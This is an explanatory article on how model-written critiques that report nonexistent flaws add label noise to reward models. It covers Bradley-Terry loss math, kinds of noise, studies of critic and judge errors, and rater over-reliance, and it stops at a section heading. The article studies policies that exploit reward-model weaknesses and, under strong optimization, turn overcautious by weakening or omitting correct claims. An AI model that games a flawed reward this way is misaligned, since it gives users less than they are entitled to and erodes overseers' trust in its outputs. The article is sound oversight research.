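# False-positive critiques and label noise in reward models

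## Reward models, critiques and the kinds of label noise

A reward model gives each answer from a language model a numerical score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. In some set-ups the rater first reads a critique of each answer, a short account of its flaws that is usually written by a model. Critiques contain mistakes, and one that reports a flaw the answer does not have can lead the rater to pick the worse answer. That wrong choice then enters the reward model's training data as label noise, the general term for errors in the labels a model learns from.

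Suppose a program has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Program A loops over `range(1, n + 1)`, which is correct because Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit. Program B loops over `range(1, n)` and so leaves out n. The critic, a model used to point out flaws, writes that A's loop runs one step too far and reports no flaw in B. The rater is in a hurry, cannot run the code, and prefers B. The dataset now contains the entry "B beats A", but not the critique that led to it.

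The example is invented, but the mistake is common. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one benchmark when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed a fault in the logic, often without a counterexample. In 14.1% it relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, and in 13.2% it made a boundary claim like the one against program A. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may well have fallen since. They also judged one program at a time, so the study doesn't show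 how often a rater comparing two programs would accept such a claim.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of the first answer winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

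Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

To fit the scores, developers minimize the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

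$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{winner}}) - r(x, y_{\text{loser}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model already scores program A two points above program B. A label that agrees adds a loss of 0.13, while the wrong label from the example adds 2.13. The size of each label's gradient on the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the opposite outcome, which is 0.88 for the wrong label and 0.12 for a right one. One surprising label therefore outweighs about seven expected ones. If the model is flexible enough, the scores settle where the gradients cancel, which happens when the predicted share of wins matches the recorded share. The reward model thus learns the recorded preferences, errors included, because the loss does not distinguish a rater's real opinion from one produced by a false flaw report.

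The next stage trains the policy, which is the usual name for the language model at this point, to earn a high score. Developers rarely let it chase the score freely. Liu and colleagues describe the danger: the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

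$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. The objective has a known exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses this solution.

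The policy therefore magnifies errors in the reward model. If false flaw reports have lowered the score of some kind of answer by one point, the odds of that answer against any other fall by a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$, where the policy has practically stopped giving such answers. "Optimization pressure" below means how far training moves the policy from its starting point toward high reward, and a small $\tau$ means a lot of it.

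### Where a critique can enter

The idea of giving evaluators model-written critiques comes largely from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which found that people checking summaries reported about 50% more flaws when they had such critiques. The critic had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. The researchers used separate scores to decide whether to ask for a critique and whether to keep it.

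In the programming example, a human reads the critique before making the comparison. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known critic for this purpose, OpenAI's CriticGPT. The human reader may check a false report, dismiss it or believe it, and any error it causes ends up in the label.

A model can also take the rater's place. A generative reward model writes a critique of both answers and then states which it prefers, and developers commonly train it by rewarding verdicts that match a known preference label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* that with only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily reach the right one from an unreliable critique, and the training then reinforces that critique too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some 20 to 30%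 of leading judges' correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, meaning one that failed to match the main points of a human critique. This figure mixes invented flaws with trivial complaints, but it does show that many bad critiques don't lead to a wrong label.

Some designs split judging between two models. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), one model writes a critique, and a second model reads it before choosing between the answers. The second model does not see which answer the first preferred, and it is instructed to review the critique independently and look for mistakes. These precautions are sensible, but the second model still starts from the first model's criticisms.

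Other methods include the critique in the reward model's input. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee and colleagues (2025) used critiques from a language model, and high-quality ones made their reward models more accurate for the same amount of data. In Critic-RM, the system Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, the reward model writes its own critique and then scores the answer and the critique together. The human preference labels do not change, so a false flaw report corrupts the reward model's input, which theories of label noise do not directly cover. Yu and colleagues also add a safeguard that the other methods lack. They discard training pairs on which the critic's average scores contradict the human choice. After training, there is no label to check against, and a false report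 can directly lower an answer's score. They also try averaging the score over several critiques, which helps only if the critiques do not all repeat the same mistake.

The most direct approach skips comparisons and uses the critic's verdict as the reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system for mathematical proofs in which a verifier looks for issues in a proof, and its assessment is used to train the model that writes the proofs. If the verifier makes up an issue, this directly lowers the policy's reward, with no rater to question the issue first. The developers added a further check, meta-verification, to reduce hallucinated issues.

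So the theory of noisy labels applies most cleanly to critique-informed comparisons, where a human or a model compares two answers after reading critiques of them. For the other routes, the theory is an analogy, and sometimes a loose one.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

The literature on critics and the literature on verifiers use "positive" and "negative" in opposite ways. A critic looks for flaws, so its "positive" is a reported flaw, and a false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist. A verifier decides whether an answer is correct, so its "positive" is a pass, and the critic's false positive in the example above would be a verifier's false negative. Jin and Chen call the rejection of a correct program a false negative, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses the same term when the judge marks a program as wrong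 even though it passes its tests.

From here on, a false-positive critique, or false flaw report, is a critique that reports a flaw the answer does not have. A missed flaw is a real flaw that the critique leaves out. A wrongful rejection is a verdict that rejects a correct answer, and a wrongful acceptance is a verdict that accepts a wrong one.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge*, some judges wrongly rejected correct code because it was slow. The complaint may have been true, but the judges were not asked to assess speed. Such a nitpick can move a rater in the same direction as a false flaw report, though it is not strictly one.

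### Four kinds of noise and one formula

Here, a clean label is the preference the same rater would have given without the critique's false reports. It serves as the baseline for deciding which labels are wrong, but it can itself be mistaken. For example, an unaided rater might miss the bug in program B and prefer B for its tidy layout.

Even clean labels are random, because the Bradley-Terry model only makes the better answer more likely to be preferred. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from that model contradicted the noiseless order, and the trend under study still held, with a slightly looser fit. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) use "noise" and "corruption" only for error added to this randomness. That sense is useful here too, because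 the logistic loss already accounts for the randomness but not for errors the critic introduces.

A flip is a recorded label that is the opposite of the clean one. Each pair of answers has two flip rates. The first, $a$, is the chance of a flip when the first answer is the clean winner, and the second, $b$, is the chance when the second answer is. The kinds of noise differ in what $a$ and $b$ may depend on.

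| Kind of noise | Flip rates | Example from critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | $a = b$, the same for every pair | In one comparison in twenty, on any subject, a software fault attaches the critiques to the wrong answers, and the rater follows them. |
| Class-conditional | $a$ and $b$ may differ, but are the same for every pair | The critic invents more flaws in whichever answer it reads first, so labels flip more often when the first answer is better. |
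| Instance-dependent | $a = b$, but the rate varies from pair to pair | The critic guesses when programs run several processes at once, and labels on such pairs flip more often, whichever program is better. |
| Instance- and label-dependent | $a$ and $b$ may differ, and both vary from pair to pair | The critic reports "missing error handling" in short programs, so the label flips when the short program is the better one and stays put when it is the worse. |

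Nishimori and colleagues show that class-conditional noise in comparisons amounts to symmetric noise at the average rate, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and swapping them swaps the label. For example, if labels flip 10% of the time when the first answer is better and 30% when the second is, and the answers appear in random order, the reward model is in effect trained on labels that flip 20% of the time, whichever answer is better.

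Their own illustration, however, is easy to misread. They imagine an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. If GPT-4's answer comes first in every pair, one can describe the error by position. But even when the order is shuffled, the label is wrong exactly when GPT-4's answer is the worse one. This is instance- and label-dependent noise, and shuffling doesn't remove it. A critic that objects to one type of answer behaves the same way.

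Menon and colleagues give one formula that covers all four kinds. Let $p$ be the clean probability that the first answer wins. The probability $q$ that the records show it winning is then

$$q = (1 - a)\,p + b\,(1 - p)$$

The first term covers the wins that survive, and the second covers the losses that false reports have turned into wins. Menon and colleagues assume that $a + b$ is below 1 for every pair. When the sum is exactly 1, the formula becomes $q = b$, and the label carries no information about the clean preference, as with GPT-4's admirer. When the sum is below 1 and $a$ and $b$ are known for the pair, one can solve for the clean probability, $p = (q - b)/(1 - a - b)$. Corrections to the loss function start from this equation.

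The kind of label noise can matter more than the amount. Suppose raters without a critic would pick program A over program B in 60% of cases. If symmetric noise flips 20% of the labels, A's recorded share falls to 56% and the gap between the two fitted scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, but A stays ahead. Now suppose instead that the critic flags every `n + 1` as an error, so that a fifth of A's wins become losses and none of B's wins change. A's share drops to 48% and the reward model ranks B first, even though only 12% of the labels are wrong instead of 20%. One-sided noise at this rate reverses the order of any pair whose noise-free preference rate is between 50% and 62.5%. Pairs with a clearer preference keep their order, but by a smaller margin.

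False flaw reports tend to produce the one-sided pattern. An invented flaw in the worse answer only reinforces the choice the rater was already going to make, so flips come from invented flaws in the better answer. This means $a$ and $b$ are equal only if the critic's invented flaws are equally likely to tip the comparison against either answer. Whether real critics come close to this is an empirical question.

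There are four broad views of such errors, some of which are compatible. The first is that they average out, so that with enough comparisons they narrow the gaps between scores but do not change the order of the answers. The second is that they act as a penalty on whatever the critic tends to flag, so that a policy under strong optimization pressure becomes too cautious and qualifies, weakens or omits claims it could correctly have made. The third is that the loss function should be corrected, either by using estimates of the flip rates or by choosing a loss that tolerates flips. The fourth is that the critic should be corrected so that fewer false reports reach the rater.

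## How a false flaw report becomes a wrong preference label

A false flaw report flips a label only if the critic invents a flaw in the better answer and the rater believes it. The flip rate is roughly the product of those two probabilities, so it stays low if either the critic rarely invents flaws or the rater checks every report. Researchers have mostly measured the two probabilities separately and have studied critics more than raters, so estimates of the flip rate are still partly guesses.

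### False reports from CriticGPT

The error rates in the 2024 CriticGPT study are out of date, but its design is still useful. Grading a critique requires knowing what is wrong with the answer, and for ordinary code often nobody knows. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then read four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed anything severe, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", the form's term for a hallucinated bug.

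Both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. Both models also reported far more nonexistent bugs than the reviewers did, though CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. When contractors edited a draft from CriticGPT, the rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks was between the human rate and the model's. The contractors often deleted the model's comments, but they also often kept them word for word. Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, and the researchers could adjust this trade-off with a search procedure.

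The ratings for fake problems are less reliable than those for planted bugs. Contractors agreed well on whether a critique mentioned a bug already described to them, and noticeably less on the other questions. One of the published samples suggests why. A programmer had written functions to encrypt and decrypt a string with PyCryptodome, a Python library. CriticGPT flagged the code for importing the library as `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name `Cryptodome`, and for discarding the tag that would reveal tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. It is probably the one about the name, since the standard PyCryptodome package does install as `Crypto`, while the warning about the tag is sound. Both comments are written in the same confident tone, so a rater who doesn't know the library can't tell from the text which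 one is valid.

One result looks like strong evidence that critics find real flaws. Researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Whenever the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Separately, a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

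Some of that gap is surely real, because people miss things. But the only check on the lowered ratings was the judgement of the reviewer who had just read the critique. A reviewer who believed a hallucinated problem would also lower the rating, and that would count as a success in the experiment. The two percentages also describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a re-rating with no such filter. If the critic had flagged half of the answers, the reviewers would have marked down 12% of the whole set, which is much closer to 6%. Separating detection from persuasion would require experts who judge the answers without seeing the critiques, or false critiques deliberately attached to good answers.

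In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the study, OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, but does not say how often.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to a critique-informed comparison with a known right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, each with a critique. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The critic was an early version that mostly failed to spot the bugs, so the result is weak evidence about false reports. It does show that a critic can be good at finding planted bugs without improving labels.

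### False reports from newer models

Most of the newer measurements concern model judges that pass or fail a single answer. A wrongful rejection differs slightly from a false flaw report, but a judge that has to explain why it rejected a correct answer will nearly always report a false flaw.

For code, Jin and Chen found that models rejected between 22.5% and 91.9% of correct programs, depending on the model, the benchmark and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent of their five models, rejected 26.2% of correct programs on the HumanEval benchmark when it only had to answer yes or no, and 36.0% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. On another benchmark, MBPP, the same change raised its rejection rate from 58.5% to 62.3%. MBPP's task descriptions are very short, so some of those rejections may rest on defensible readings of a vague request. Asking GPT-4o for an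 explanation and a fix on MBPP cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to nearly zero, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Asking for an explanation without a fix does not always make a model stricter. Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs.

These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the written explanations could not have led the models to reject answers. Writing the critique first may cause more false rejections. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges that wrote their critique before the verdict passed fewer answers than judges that gave the verdict first, so they caught more bad answers but also rejected more good ones. A rater who reads a critique before choosing is in a similar position, though people may not respond as models do.

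*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which is how often a model's suggested change would turn correct code into incorrect code. In the worst configuration, this happened to 24.8% of correct code blocks, each of which received both a false flaw report and a faulty fix.

Similar complaints arise with mathematical proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sorts the rejections of expert-verified proofs into two types. One is over-strictness, such as rejecting a stability argument because it uses a standard linear approximation without rederiving it. The other is a mismatch of conventions. For example, one verifier rejected a proof for building the Borel sets, a standard family of sets, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

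False flaw reports can recur when the same checker is run again. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested standard model checkers three times on 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. The checkers kept flagging some of the same valid proofs, either for gaps that were not there or for notation that mathematicians normally leave unexplained. Another checker, built to confirm each flaw before reporting it, passed 8 of the 11 valid proofs and stopped at the other three because of ambiguous conventions.

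Strong critics make this mistake too. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it. On one of ten research problems in a public challenge, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but human referees judged the final version correct up to minor revisions. Some of the critic's complaints about earlier drafts may well have been fair. On another problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected.

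Accepting a wrong answer is often a more common error than rejecting a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, concludes that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting. One model verifier it covers wrongly accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But a reward model in the same review leaned the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a manual check of a proof verifier found 13 errors, of which ten were too lenient and three too strict. The false-report rate varies between AI critics, so it has to be measured for each critic on the answers that critic will review.

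Current models can also grade harshly without inventing flaws. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares model graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects marked out of 100. On average, Opus 5.5 marked 41 points below the assistants and GPT-6 Sol 48 points below, though the assistants may have been generous and the models used a slightly different rubric. A constant penalty doesn't affect comparisons, because subtracting 41 points from both answers doesn't change which scores higher. A label can flip when the penalty is larger for the better answer. Opus 5.5's marks tracked the assistants' fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the much milder Haiku 4.5.

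False flaw reports are unevenly distributed across answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked physics answers without a reference solution. On nine questions, all five gave zero to an answer that a human marker had given full marks. These tended to be estimates with no single right value, numerical answers whose acceptable tolerance was a matter of judgement, and sound explanations in an unexpected form. Models making independent errors would seldom have agreed on the same nine, so something about those answers leads models to report false flaws.

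### Whether the rater believes the report

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observed both the critic and the judge in one experiment. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were competitive programming problems, which have hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The experiment used five pairings of strong and weak models. The table gives the critic's objections and the judge's rejections as shares of all answers, right and wrong. "Without critic" means that the judge saw only the answer, and "with critic" means that it also saw the critic's opening statement.

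| Strong model and judge | Task | Critic objects to a correct answer | Judge rejects a correct answer (without → with critic) | Judge does its own checking (without → with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.8% | 10.8% → 0.0% | 78% → 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 1.7% | 21.0% → 0.8% | 98% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 3.5% | 4.7% → 3.4% | 94% → 97% |
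| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 3.0% | 3.7% → 3.2% | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 10.7% | 13.8% → 11.4% | 61% → 25% |

Critics fabricated objections to 0.8% to 1.7% of logic answers and 3.0% to 10.7% of code answers. As a share of correct answers, the only ones where a fabricated objection is possible, the rate ranges from about 1.3% to 16.4% across all five pairings. In every pairing, the critics missed real flaws more often than they invented flaws, though only narrowly in the weakest. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to plausibility. A made-up rule for a logic puzzle has to fit several worked examples, while a made-up program trace looks convincing to anyone who isn't running the program. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the step that lowers a counter at the end of each round, and said the program printed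 -1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

The last column shows two groups of judges. Those in the top three rows checked the critic's objection by re-deriving the rule or tracing the code themselves. In full debates, where both sides also gave speeches, these three were clearly better at judging answers than when they heard only from the proposer. The other two summarized the critic's statement and weighed it as testimony, and they showed no measurable improvement. The percentages cover only correct verdicts and are based on another model, Claude Opus, reading the transcripts with no human spot-check, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact numbers.

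A judge that doesn't check a critic's report may still reject it. In one transcript, the gpt-oss judge dismissed a true report that a program failed when its input was zero, wrongly claiming that the code handled zero as a special case. Such rejections make it hard to estimate the chance that a judge will believe a report it hasn't checked.

As the column on wrongful rejections shows, adding a critic lowered the rate in all five pairings, and by a large margin on the logic puzzles. This is probably because judges find nonexistent flaws on their own, and a critic that agrees with a correct answer makes them less likely to reject it. The rates combine cases in which the critic objected with cases in which it agreed, so they don't give the probability that a judge believes a false objection. They do show that a critic can improve the labels overall while its false reports still flip some of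 them. The remaining errors may also be less random than the ones the critic removed. The judges assessed single answers, so the rates for comparisons could be different.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave model judges a deliberately weak hint that contradicted their original verdict. The hint turned 11% of correct verdicts wrong on average, ranging from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 14% for Qwen3-235B. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested judges that label text as, for example, safe or unsafe. When someone challenged their verdicts, the changes mostly moved away from the right answer. After a single challenge, yes-or-no verdicts flipped three to four times as often as ratings on a graded scale. A comparison of two responses also has two possible verdicts, so it may be similarly fragile.

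The effect of a false flaw report on human raters depends a lot on which parts of it they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini while showing them different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The key comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Where it was wrong, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time. Showing them its reasoning and verdicts significantly lowered their accuracy. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence did not lower it (64.0%), and where the fact-checker was right, the same evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores lowered overall accuracy.

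A critique resembles reasoning plus a verdict much more than a list of quotations, so this is a bad sign for comparisons that use critiques. However, the fact-checker's mistakes included false approvals as well as false alarms, and Jain and colleagues do not separate the two in these figures.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result. On questions where a model had little confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, and neither rose nor fell significantly where they were wrong. Showing two competing answers may partly explain why the wrong suggestions did no measurable harm. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI arguments side by side, both the over-reliance and the benefit disappeared.

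Checking a claimed bug nearly always takes more work than accepting it, and the extra work can also discourage people from correcting mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favorably.

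In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code, some starting from a review written by ChatGPT. Those developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and looked mostly at the lines it pointed to, yet found no more serious problems than developers working alone. The 89% covers all the issues ChatGPT raised, whether true or false, so it doesn't measure how often developers believed false reports. It does suggest that people seldom reject a ready-made complaint. CriticGPT's contractors deleted comments more freely, perhaps because their whole job was to produce a good critique.

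Extra raters may not help if they all read the same critique. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read one AI-written critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one paper and four readers. If shared critiques do make ratings more similar, four labels based on one false report provide little more information than one label.

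### A worked pair

No experiment so far has measured both how often a critic reports a false flaw and how often the rater believes it on the same set of comparisons, so this example assumes both rates. Suppose a detailed answer makes 10 checkable claims, a hedged answer to the same question makes 2, and all 12 are true. The detailed answer may be better because it says more, or the hedged one may be better because the question called for brevity. The critic falsely flags each claim with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If it flags only the better answer, the rater believes the report with probability 0.8 and, if so, switches to the worse answer. If it flags both answers or neither, the label doesn't change.

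The chance that the critic flags at least one claim is then very different for the two answers:

$$f_{\text{detailed}} = 1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.401, \qquad f_{\text{hedged}} = 1 - 0.95^{2} = 0.0975$$

A flip needs a flag on the better answer, no flag on the worse one, and a rater who believes it:

$$\text{detailed answer better:} \quad 0.401 \times (1 - 0.0975) \times 0.8 = 0.290$$

$$\text{hedged answer better:} \quad 0.0975 \times (1 - 0.401) \times 0.8 = 0.047$$

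The label flips 29.0% of the time when the detailed answer is better and 4.7% of the time when the hedged one is. The rates differ even though the critic treats every claim alike, because the detailed answer gives it five times as many chances to go wrong. The gap is large enough that a reward model could rank the hedged answer higher even if 60% of raters would otherwise choose the detailed one.

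The imbalance hardly depends on the assumed 0.8 chance that the rater believes a false report, because that number multiplies both flip rates. If a sceptical rater believes only 11% of false reports, the rates fall to 0.040 and 0.006, still about six to one. A better critic also lowers both rates but leaves most of the imbalance. At a false-flag rate of 0.01 per claim, the flip rates are 0.075 and 0.014, and as the false-flag rate falls further, their ratio approaches five to one, the ratio of the claim counts. If the rater instead counts flags and switches to the answer with fewer, the flip rates are 0.296 and 0.047, almost the same as before.

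The argument depends more on the assumption that false flags accumulate with each claim. Some checkers do work this way. For example, the fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into its factual claims and passes it only if every claim holds, so one false flag is enough to fail a long sentence. Other checkers wrongly penalize missing detail. The over-strict verifiers in *AdvancedMathBench* rejected proofs for leaving out routine steps, and a critic that did the same would flag the shorter answer more often, reversing the imbalance. Whether longer or shorter answers receive more false flags depends on the critic and the subject.

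The other main assumption is that the critic's errors on different claims are independent. A critic that misreads one convention may wrongly flag every claim that uses it and no others. In the extreme case, where the critic wrongly flags either all the claims in an answer or none of them, ten claims carry no more risk than one. The table shows this case and several others, all with the same values of 0.05 and 0.8.

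| Pair and critic | Flip rate if the first answer is better | Flip rate if the second is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 claims against 2 | 0.290 | 0.047 |
| 10 claims against 10 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 2 claims against 2 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10 against 2, critic checks only two claims per answer | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10 against 2, claims in an answer stand or fall together | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The top row shows instance- and label-dependent noise, which shuffling the answers does not remove. If both answers in every comparison had the same number of claims, the noise would depend only on the instance. Labels would flip more often between two long answers than between two short ones, but the flips would not favour either answer in a pair.

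Symmetric noise would also require every answer in the dataset to have the same chance of a false flag, and raters to be equally ready to believe a false report about any of them. Differences in belief could in principle offset unequal chances of a false flag, but in the worked pair, a rater who believed 80% of false reports about the hedged answer would have to believe only 13% of those about the detailed one. A simpler way to offset the imbalance would be for the critic to check exactly two randomly chosen claims in every answer, but it would then miss any real flaw in the other eight claims of the detailed answer.

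## The case that false reports average out

Random mistakes in a large dataset tend to cancel out, and theorems show that many kinds of label noise do too. Wrong labels still narrow the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, but the better answer stays ahead, and a policy trained on these scores still improves. Each theorem relies on an assumption about how the rate of wrong labels varies, and its result may not hold if that assumption is false.

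### Errors tied to position

Position bias, such as a critic's habit of inventing more flaws in the answer it reads first, amounts to symmetric noise at the average rate. The proof by Nishimori and colleagues starts from the reward model's prediction, which depends on the difference between two scores and so changes sign when the answers trade places. The label changes sign too. The entry "A first, B second, first wins" therefore adds exactly the same loss as "B first, A second, second wins". Now toss a coin for every entry in the dataset, and on heads swap both the answers and the label. No reward model's loss changes. In the swapped dataset, however, the first answer is the clean winner half the time, and labels flip equally often whichever position holds the winner. If the first answer was originally the clean winner in a share $\pi$ of the pairs, and labels flipped at rate $a$ when it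 was and at rate $b$ when it was not, the common flip rate is

$$\pi a + (1 - \pi)\, b$$

In their illustration, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and those labels never flip. When the second answer is better, the label flips half the time. This has the same effect on the loss as flipping 10% of all labels at random.

The swap doesn't change the order in which the critic and the rater read the pair, so it cannot remove a bias that is already in the labels. Suppose A came first with probability $s$ when they read it. A's wins then flip at the rate $sa + (1-s)b$, and B's wins at $(1-s)a + sb$. These rates are equal only if $a = b$ or $s = 1/2$. The average rate is right for the dataset as a whole, but it describes each pair only if the order was random at the time of reading. Developers can easily randomize the order at that stage, and then they no longer need to worry about position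 bias.

### The better answer keeps its majority

A single flip rate for every pair is unrealistic. Menon and colleagues analyse instance-dependent noise, in which each pair has its own flip rate $f$, the same whichever answer is better. With $a = b = f$, the formula that links the clean share $p$ to the recorded share $q$ simplifies to

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

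Label noise with flip rate $f$ multiplies the better answer's lead by $1 - 2f$. At a flip rate of 30%, a 60% preference becomes 54%. As long as $f$ is below one half, the multiplier is positive, so whichever answer would have won most of the clean labels also wins most of the recorded ones. The best possible classifier is therefore the same for both sets of labels, which is their Corollary 3 applied to plain classification error.

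No real model is the best possible one, so they also bound the damage for imperfect models. A model's regret is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest achievable one. A pair that the model ranks wrongly adds to its regret in proportion to the better answer's lead, and noisy labels understate that lead by the factor $1 - 2f$. Dividing by the smallest such factor in the dataset gives their Proposition 4:

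$$\text{clean regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 - 2 f_{\max}} \times \text{noisy regret}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate of any pair. The multiplier is 1.7 when $f_{\max}$ is 20%, 5 when it is 40% and 10 when it is 45%. A second version of the bound is less sensitive to a few very noisy pairs, but it depends less favourably on the noisy regret.

None of this requires a special loss function. Menon and colleagues point out that standard convex losses, including the logistic loss, can drive the noisy regret towards zero if the model is flexible enough. This condition is harder for a reward model to meet than it looks, because a network of any size has to explain every comparison with one score per answer. Menon and colleagues warn that the clean and noisy optima can differ when the learner must choose from a restricted family of models.

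An example with three answers is enough to show the problem. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 1.5, 1.3 and 0, each pair is compared equally often, and false reports flip labels only when A is compared with C.

| Pair | Clean share | Flip rate | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| B over C | 79% | 0% | 79% |
| A over C | 82% | 30% | 63% |

A still wins most of its comparisons with each rival, as the theorem guarantees. But when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 118 and B wins 124, so the reward model ranks B first. Some scores would agree with the majority on all three pairs, but minimizing the logistic loss does not produce them.

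### When the whole ranking survives

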